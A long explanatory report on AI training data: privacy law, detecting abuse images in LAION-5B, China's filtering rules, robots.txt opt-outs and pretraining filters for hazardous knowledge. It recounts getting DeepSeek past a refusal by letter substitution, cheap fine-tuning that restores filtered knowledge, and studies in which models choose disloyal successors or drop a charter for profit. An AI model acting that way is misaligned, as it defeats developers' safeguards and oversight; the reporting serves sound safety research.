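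The critique is right about verification, but filters are more useful than it implies. If nobody can get the forum member's diagnosis out of a model, he avoids much of the harm. But filters can fail, and if the developer publishes the model's parameters, other people can run it without any filter.

### A looser rule that is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, amending the GDPR to say that developers may rely on legitimate interest for AI. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets incidentally. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the legitimate interest clause in April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented that decision as final, but on 21 October the Council reversed it and agreed on its own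 version of the clause.

According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Council's text would still require a developer to weigh people's interests against its own, and would still let those people object. Sensitive data would be allowed in a training set only if it got there by accident. A developer that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

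In the privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation" and says AI companies' profits would typically override people's privacy. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, because weighing both sides' interests is part of the legal basis the new article cites. Still, noyb is right that the rights and duties the Council mentions as safeguards already apply without the new article. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank report, supports the Commission's original clause because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European developers.

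None of this has changed the law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can start only after that.

### Illegal images and lists of known files

Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so no court weighs the developer's interests. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that links to such images were nonetheless in LAION-5B, the collection of nearly six billion image links that was also at issue in Robert Kneschke's copyright suit.

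Thiel could not lawfully browse the dataset for such images, so he relied on tools that report a match without showing the picture. LAION had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and he used the scores to choose which links to check. He sent those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a string of numbers describing its patterns of light and dark. The numbers stay nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture, so PhotoDNA can compare them with a list made from images analysts have already identified as illegal. Thiel then searched for images that resembled the matches and ran a classifier to find illegal images not already on the list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to examine such material, helped verify the results.

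Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and he had concentrated on images with high scores. LAION took the dataset offline and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking its links and image fingerprints against lists from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report.

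The organisations that keep lists of known illegal images share them only with approved partners, partly because offenders could use them to test whether an image would be detected. A developer with access can remove a listed image without looking at it or knowing why it was listed. But the developer has to trust the organisation's judgement, and can't use the list to find images that no analyst has seen.

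Cleaning the dataset also did not change models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data included part of LAION-5B, without added safeguards. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face only in August 2024, when many people already had their own copies.

### China's limits on each source

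China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must use lawful sources for training, and their services must not produce banned content, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, promotes terrorism or is obscene. These categories cover both content that most governments restrict and ordinary political criticism, and the authorities decide where the limits are.

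A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, turned the measures into a procedure. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025 and kept the main threshold of 5%. The developer's work on training data runs roughly as follows:

1. It takes a random sample from each source before collecting. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy", it must not use the source.
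2. It checks again after collecting, with the same limit.
3. It filters the remaining data with keyword lists, classifiers and human inspection.
4. It assesses the whole collection. Under the 2024 document, people inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must pass, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must pass.

Developers are therefore expected to reject any website that exceeds the 5% limit and to remove the bad pages from websites that don't. The 2024 document also tells developers not to collect pages that robots.txt disallows. China is one of the few countries whose official AI rules mention robots.txt.

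The standard is formally voluntary, but developers use it to prepare the security assessment they file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching a public service. They may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. Officials can demand an explanation of where the training data came from. They also question the model directly, which is much easier than checking trillions of tokens. The 2024 document requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse.

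A model can pass such a test and still have learned the forbidden facts. In January 2025 The Guardian found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests when asked directly, but it described the man who stood in front of the tanks when the reporter asked it to replace some letters with numbers. The model had evidently learned about him in training, so the restriction was at least partly on its answers rather than on its training data.

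### Definitions, detection and proof

| | Personal data in the EU | Child abuse images | Prohibited content in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | Legislators in general terms, then regulators and courts | Criminal law, with trained analysts judging each image | The state, in broad categories |
| How developers find it | Excluded sites, format filters and individual requests | Lists of known files, plus classifiers for new ones | Samples of each source, keywords and classifiers |
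| Who checks the training data | Regulators, if they investigate | Nobody routinely | The developer or a hired assessor, who reports to the state |

China's sampling works for content that is common on a site, but it would almost never find something as rare as the images in LAION-5B. Thiel's 3,226 suspected entries were about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had roughly a 0.2% chance of including even one. Checking files against a list of known ones can find rare items in a huge collection, but someone has to find and label each item first. Such lists also work better for photographs than for text. Text is so easy to reword that a developer would need a classifier to assess the meaning of every document.

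Some restricted content is also hard to define. Trained analysts can usually agree on whether a photograph shows child abuse, so developers have little reason to dispute a list built from their decisions. Whether a forum post is sensitive, or a news story harms the national image, depends much more on who is judging. A broad definition also makes a cautious developer more likely to exclude whole subjects from the training data, which is one reason critics of safety filtering worry about censorship.

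Thiel could investigate LAION-5B because LAION had published its links. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do the same for the training data behind Claude or ChatGPT. A European regulator could demand access to that data under the GDPR, but it would need to inspect the final training set, not just the developer's description of its filters, to confirm that the developer had removed something.

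## How much have opt-outs changed what models learn?

Website opt-outs cover less than a tenth of the text in the main English training collections that researchers have checked. One team trained small models with and without that text, and they did about equally well on general knowledge. The models differed slightly in medicine and in how much of a newspaper's wording they could repeat. Many developers probably lose even less text, because an opt-out does not affect the copies they already hold.

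### How much text do opt-outs cover?

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training collections drawn from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each collection, plus a random sample of 10,000 others. They used the Wayback Machine to retrieve each site's robots.txt file and terms of service, month by month, from 2016 to April 2024.

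In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the web collections came from sites that completely disallowed at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection (over 28% in C4). Among large news sites, it reached nearly 45%.

Those figures overstate how much any one developer could lose, because a site counted as restricted if it refused even one crawler on the list. Among C4's largest sites, refusals of OpenAI covered 25.9% of the tokens, refusals of Google's AI training 9.8%, and refusals of Meta 4.1%. The refusals also removed nothing from the three collections themselves. The most recent, Dolma, ends in June 2023, two months before OpenAI announced GPTBot.

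Terms of service looked much stricter, with roughly half the tokens coming from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, although the estimate for RefinedWeb has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Few crawlers read such terms, so the figure matters more for lawsuits than for what models have learned.

Longpre and colleagues were about right when they predicted that robots.txt refusals would cover another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to a different collection, which removed 8% of its tokens.

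Newer counts cover sites rather than tokens. In October 2026, Lawenda found that the share of listed sites with opt-outs ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of the Czech opt-outs came from Shoptet, an online shop platform that appears to have opted its customers' sites out of training in a single release that August or September. Without Shoptet, the Czech figure would be 0.84%. The number of sites opting out can therefore jump even when little more than product pages is removed from training data.

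Lawenda also found that site lists built from Common Crawl missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block CCBot rarely get onto those lists. The token counts have a similar gap, since text that Common Crawl never collected isn't counted as a loss.

### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues studied what a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a set of English pages that Hugging Face selected from Common Crawl for their educational content. To make a compliant version, they removed every page whose site, as of January 2025, disallowed all crawlers or any of eleven named AI crawlers, regardless of when the page was collected. The mix of subjects barely changed, though the shares of news and science shrank a little and the share of personal blogs grew.

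They define the data compliance gap as the difference in test scores between a model trained on the non-compliant set and an otherwise identical model trained on the compliant one. If the first model scores 50% and the second 48%, respecting opt-outs has cost two points. They measured it in two ways:

1. They trained models from scratch on each set. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and saw 100 billion tokens.
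2. They took a model that had seen only compliant text and trained it a little longer, with or without some of the withheld pages. During this last stage the training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. The method is cheaper, and it imitates a developer that buys access to restricted text late in training.

The models trained from scratch gave these results. MMLU, one of the ten tests in the average, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

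| Training text | Average on ten general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Compliant | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Compliant, with 1,158 news publishers also removed | 42.6% | 31.8% |

The gap in general knowledge was about zero, even when the team removed the news publishers, which accounted for another 4% of the tokens. Fan and colleagues think smaller sites and republished articles made up for the missing text. In a separate test of factual knowledge, the compliant model did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead a model.

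Both models were weak, though. They scored near the 25% that random guessing would get on MMLU, so they had little knowledge to lose. The largest difference on any of the ten tests was five points in favour of the compliant model, which is hard to explain except by chance. An experiment this noisy could miss a real loss of a point or two. Larger models also retain more of their training data, so they might lose more.

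For specialised subjects, the team returned withheld pages late in training. These are the scores after the longer of two runs, 1.7 trillion tokens in all:

| Pages returned | Test | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Questions from biomedical papers (PubMedQA) | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medical | Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| News | Facts from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
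| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Maths and science | School and introductory college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Medicine was the only field in which both tests improved. The withheld pages came from publishers such as JAMA Network, BioMed Central and WebMD. But in the shorter training run, of 100 billion tokens, adding the medical pages slightly lowered the PubMedQA score, from 57.4 to 57.0. Adding them also raised the score on facts that change over time by 1.3 points, for no obvious reason, so some of the medical gain may also be chance. Medicine may also stand out partly because more text was restored, since the withheld medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about one billion. Opt-outs probably cause a small loss in medical knowledge, but its size is very uncertain.

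### Apertus

Several of the same researchers worked on Apertus, the Swiss models whose makers applied opt-outs from January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The English figure matches the one for FineWeb-Edu, but the two projects used much the same method on overlapping text, so neither independently confirms the other.

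Owners of non-English sites may opt out less often. The team may also have missed more of their opt-outs, since it checked at most a million of these sites across more than 1,800 languages.

The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, did better on multilingual tests than other fully open models and some whose makers keep their data secret. Honouring later refusals is therefore practical at a much larger scale than the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment. But nobody trained a second Apertus with the refused pages included, so we don't know how much the missing 8% would have helped.

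### Ten years of old copies

Most developers have not said that they do what the Apertus team did. Suppose the engineer's site opened in 2014 and had 200 repair guides by the end of 2023, all of which Common Crawl had copied. In January 2024 she disallowed every AI crawler, and she has since published 30 more guides. Three developers that obey robots.txt whenever they crawl could now hold quite different text:

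| Where the developer gets its text | 200 older guides | 30 newer guides |
|---|---|---|
| Its own crawler, which it first ran in 2026 | missing | missing |
| All Common Crawl snapshots since 2014 | included | missing |
| The same snapshots, after applying her current refusal | missing | missing |

Two years after she refused, the developer that uses the snapshots as published still has 87% of her guides. It may have ten or more copies of some, but deduplication would leave one of each, so the later copies it lacks would add nothing unless she has revised the text. Even a developer that applies current refusals may not check a site as small as hers.

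In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited websites. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. The share is higher than 8% partly because popular sites refuse more often. Anyone who downloads FineWeb-Edu as published still gets all of that text.

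Publishers have tried to have the old copies deleted. Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the organization can't edit its published files, so it leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A publisher's articles may therefore still be in the older files even if a search for its site returns "no captures".

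In April 2026 a trade group wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, asking it to honour removal requests, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). A second group demanded deletion in June. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the second group's complaint that Common Crawl had confirmed some removals and later said that technical costs prevented them. Skrenta denies misleading anyone and says the organisation has been open about how slow the work is. Deletion would only help against developers that have not already downloaded the archive.

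Old copies do lose value when their subject changes. A 2016 guide to pumps is still useful, but a model can't learn who won last month's election from a 2016 newspaper. Opt-outs should therefore matter more as time passes, and new crawls may already show some effect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection behind FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens from news sources rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, though they do not claim that blocking caused the fall. They found no general decline in quality, and the share of text that passed FineWeb-Edu's educational filter rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

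### Reposts, licences and model-written text

Some text from sites that opt out of crawling stays in the training data because other sites repost it. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with pages from The New York Times' website. They found such matches in 0.354% of documents in the non-compliant set, which included sites that had opted out. After they removed the newspaper's own site and every other site that had opted out, the share was 0.267%, only about a quarter lower. Many of the remaining matches were articles republished on blogs or other news sites.

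The facts in an article spread more widely than its exact wording. The team had the DeepSeek-R1 model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions that were meant to require details from Times articles. Without being given the articles, DeepSeek-R1 then answered 91.7% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8%. Either model may have trained on the articles, learned the same facts from other sources or guessed well, but the result suggests that the questions depended on the articles less than the team intended. The team's own models were too small to settle the matter. They scored 28.9% when trained with the withheld pages and 27.5% without them, and guessing would give 25%.

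Licences give particular developers access to some of the text that publishers refuse to others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers disallowed popular AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's, which they attribute to licensing deals. For those newspapers, refusing crawlers has mostly changed which companies get the articles.

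Text written by models can also contain material from sites that opted out. In 2024 Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, about 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by the model Mixtral. Most of the prompts included an extract from a web page. A lesson based on the engineer's guide would not include her web address, so a filter based on robots.txt would let it through. A search for 50 matching words would probably miss it too. Outsiders can't estimate how much opted-out material enters training data this way, because the large developers don't publish their synthetic data.

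### Can the engineer find out?

The engineer can show that a developer ignored her opt-out only by proving that it copied her site after she refused. A chatbot's ability to explain how to fix her pump doesn't prove that the developer did so.

Researchers have developed membership inference tests, which try to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A simple version works like this:

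1. Give the model the text and record how likely it thought each actual next token was.
2. Do the same with similar text that it cannot have seen, such as an unpublished guide by the same author.
3. If the model finds the published text much more predictable, conclude that it probably trained on it.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested several methods of detecting whether a document was in a model's training data. It used models whose training data is public, and most methods did barely better than guessing. Most documents appear only once or a few times among billions in training, so each has little effect on the model. Some earlier tests had looked more accurate because they compared old pages from the training data with newer pages from outside it. They may have detected only that the training data didn't cover recent events. Outsiders also need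 the model's probabilities for each token, which companies often don't provide.

The engineer could instead paste in the start of a guide and ask the model to continue. If the model reproduced several paragraphs word for word, it almost certainly trained on some copy, but she would learn very little if it didn't. The Apertus team planted passages from old books in its training data, some of them 128 times. It also used a training method that never teaches the model to predict about 2% of tokens. That method was enough to stop the model from reciting the passages, so an outsider who relied on recitation would have wrongly concluded that the books weren't in the training data.

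Scores on such tests can't be compared across companies either. The compliant model built by Fan and colleagues repeated slightly longer stretches of Times articles than a Meta model of similar size, but that isn't evidence that Meta left the newspaper out of its training data.

Even a positive result doesn't show where the copy came from. The engineer could address this by adding a page with a unique invented sentence after her refusal takes effect. If a model later completed that sentence, she would have strong evidence. But a model is unlikely to memorise a sentence that appears only once in its training data, and if she repeated it hundreds of times, the developer's filters would probably discard the page as spam.

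Searching the training data directly is a far better way to check what a model was trained on than reading a website's server records. Anyone can search Apertus's training data, because its makers released the code to rebuild it. The New York Times got similar access by suing OpenAI, which let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. The signed delivery receipts that Chowdhury proposes would reveal no more about training than server records do.

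She would also need proof of when she refused, and sites that block the Internet Archive lose one source of that proof. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 local American news sites were limiting the Archive's access. Fan and colleagues left The Guardian out of their timeline of refusals because they could not retrieve its old files from the Archive.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish the names of their crawlers, which helps site owners write their robots.txt files, though Mehri and colleagues note that Bytespider has no such documentation. But a developer's promise that its named crawler will obey the file doesn't cover archives that someone else collected or pages the developer copied before the owner opted out.

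California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to systems released since 2022. The summary has to cover, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how much data they contain
- whether they include copyrighted works or personal information
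- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The collection dates are the most useful item for anyone worried about old copies. A developer that reports collecting web text since 2014 acknowledges that it holds pages from before most opt-outs. But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, so a developer need not list websites or explain how it treats later refusals. The EU's summary gives more detail about websites, but only the largest ones. Although AB 2013's requirements are modest, xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

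In June 2026 California's legislature was also considering AB 412, which would make developers identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. An opponent of the bill argued in Techdirt that compliance would be practically impossible because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against.

That objection is strong for copyright but much weaker for opt-outs, which depend on a page's address and the date it was copied. FineWeb-Edu already stores both for every piece of text. A developer that kept the same records could let the engineer enter her site's address and see which pages it had used and when each was copied. She would not find the reposts or the synthetic lessons, but she could check her own site without a lawsuit.

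## Does removing hazardous text from training data make a model safer?

Opt-outs remove text according to who published it, so a model can still learn the same facts from other sites. To keep a model from learning a dangerous subject, a developer can filter its training data by topic instead. Researchers have tried this on models far smaller than those behind Claude or ChatGPT. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the chosen subject and had little effect on their knowledge of most others. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information that somebody gave them, and anyone who can download such a model may be able to train the missing knowledge back in for less than $100.

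### Deep Ignorance

In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and Britain's AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a detailed test of topic filtering. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text with most of the material related to biological threats removed.

The team used a test called WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for directly testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It consists of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology that is related to such threats but harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates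 each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

The filter has two stages:

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology, and a program searched the training data for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those that it judged close to the threat-related material.

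Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For most of the data, though, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. In a shorter final stage with better text, the strictest version discarded 9.36%. Another version used the classifier in that final stage and kept nearly half of the documents the keywords had caught, so the keyword search alone must discard a good deal of ordinary science. If the engineer wrote a guide to disinfecting a well, the search could remove it for containing two of the keywords.

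Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the harder multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text, lowered scores on that version slightly further. On general tests of school subjects, common sense and reading, the filtered models showed no overall loss outside biology.

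### How long does the ignorance last?

Filtering did best against fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning meant to remove them. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

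Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing time and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is harder to obtain, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. That would deter many people, but once someone has assembled a collection, others can copy it. As a precaution, O'Brien's team did not publish the documents that its filter had removed.

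A developer can make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted them to become worse at predicting medical text. To match a model trained on unfiltered text, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone. Twenty times $100 would still be only $2,000, though this is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different models and subjects.

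### Looking up what the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one, because they had learned to read scientific English even though they had never learned the facts.

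A model with web search can find such an abstract. Filtering therefore helps mainly with information that is hard to find online or that the model would not search for. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model adds less in these cases. That is a fair point for a trained biologist, but a beginner gains more, because a capable assistant can find the right papers, explain them and work out why an attempt failed.

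Companies that run their own models can also screen searches, the pages that come back and the final answer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool without this screening. Circuit breaking made the test models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution.

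### Removing words instead of documents

A document-level filter has to keep or discard the engineer's entire guide to disinfecting wells, even if only one paragraph describes disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Radford had seen in earlier work that GPT-2 picked up some French from a few French phrases inside English pages. A document filter strict enough to catch every such phrase would also remove a lot of English text.

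Rathi and Radford tried to remove a model's medical knowledge, as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving its knowledge of biology. They filtered medical tokens (words or parts of words) in two ways, neither of which trains the model to predict them. One leaves the tokens in the model's input, and the other replaces them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering, which removes whole documents.

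The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better as the models grew. They measured the effect by calculating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth as much computing power if the filtering blanked out words, and about one thirtieth as much if it removed documents.

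The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, a far larger drop than the small, uncertain loss of biomedical knowledge from ordinary opt-outs. Scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, and biology scores fell slightly. The models often answered ordinary health questions with nonsense. One answer about bone cysts kept repeating the word "bacteria".

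Some researchers had feared that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model, which was trained on text with words blanked out, refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so this method would not suit a developer that wanted to allow one medical field and forbid another.

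### What the large developers have tried and disclosed

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They report that accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

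The effect is modest, and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. The experiment is more informative about classifiers. The team compared six methods on documents written by Claude, and the best was to ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document broke a set of written rules. But when the team used this method to double-check a smaller classifier's choices in real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter works because it does well on artificial documents, and has to train a model on the filtered data and measure its hazardous knowledge.

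Companies say much less about the models they sell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes data filtering as briefly as the card for Fable 5 did, and does not say whether the filtering covered weapons-related text. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so any filtering it did was not enough to remove that ability.

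Anthropic may also have had a reason not to filter the training data heavily. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted organisations, including life scientists. Filtering would remove hazardous knowledge from both.

OpenAI has been more specific about its open-weight model of August 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes the model card as saying the company filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". For GPT-5.6, which is not open-weight, OpenAI referred only to "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only one purpose for its data filtering, reducing personal information. The change in wording doesn't show that OpenAI stopped filtering out hazardous content.

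Outside tests suggest that OpenAI's filtering has left its main models with plenty of biological knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on three of the organisation's four knowledge benchmarks than any model it had previously tested. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hazardous questions, so the test measured what the model itself could do. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI removed, so they can't tell whether the filter was weak or the model acquired the knowledge despite thorough filtering. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

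### Text about misbehaving AI

Developers could also filter out text that might teach a model to behave badly on its own. The web contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained to predict this text may learn that AI assistants act this way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. For one model, they used keyword lists to remove about 9% of the pretraining data, covering general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-humans. For two others, they kept the original text and added artificial documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well.

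They then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. These are the shares of bad choices before any training as an assistant:

| Change to the training text | Situations that the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Removed discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
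| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to situations the new documents did not cover. Choosing at random would give a bad choice 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect indecision as much as bad intent. Some of the difference between the models remained after they all received the same assistant training. When they were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

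After training as an assistant, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Similarly, studies of toxic language have found that models that saw less of it in training were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a few documents, but much less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

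Even training on good examples may not have a lasting effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented trading charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When they made it choose between the charter and profit, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the experiment with 164 of those decisions changed to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the second model endorsed the charter about as much as the first.

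The trading game is artificial, and Baines and colleagues say that AI companies may use better methods. But their result is a reason to be cautious about relying on answers to hypothetical questions, as Tice and colleagues did. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's improved behaviour to "the composition of our pre-training data", but doesn't say what it added or removed.

### Useful science and missed passages

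Dangerous biology overlaps with the biology needed for vaccines and public health. Chen and colleagues found that when they set their filter too strictly, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. The losses in the published experiments are small, but those experiments used weak models, and an exam for students would not reveal that a model had become less useful to a virologist. A developer can limit the loss by removing passages instead of whole documents, or by choosing a more lenient threshold and accepting that more hazardous text will get through.

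No classifier will catch everything, and a capable model may learn from a few missed examples. Rathi and Radford deliberately tested poor classifiers and found that errors made filtering less effective. Lowering the threshold, so that the classifier removed more text when it was unsure, recovered much of the effect in models with enough training. This also removes some harmless text. Filtering is harder still because web text comes in hundreds of languages, and an English keyword list will miss translations.

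An average decline in ability can also hide cases where filtering had little effect. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from sentences. The largest model became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. But most of the decline came from one family of viruses, and some others showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 or less.

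### Could a stronger model work it out?

A model could also reconstruct a missing fact from related science that the filter left in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data and whether larger models need more filtering. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

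The experiments so far seem to show the opposite. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same. But even as the gap widens, the filtered model can get better at what the filter was meant to prevent. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered version's score on viral mutations rose by 0.071 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the unfiltered version's rose by 0.196.

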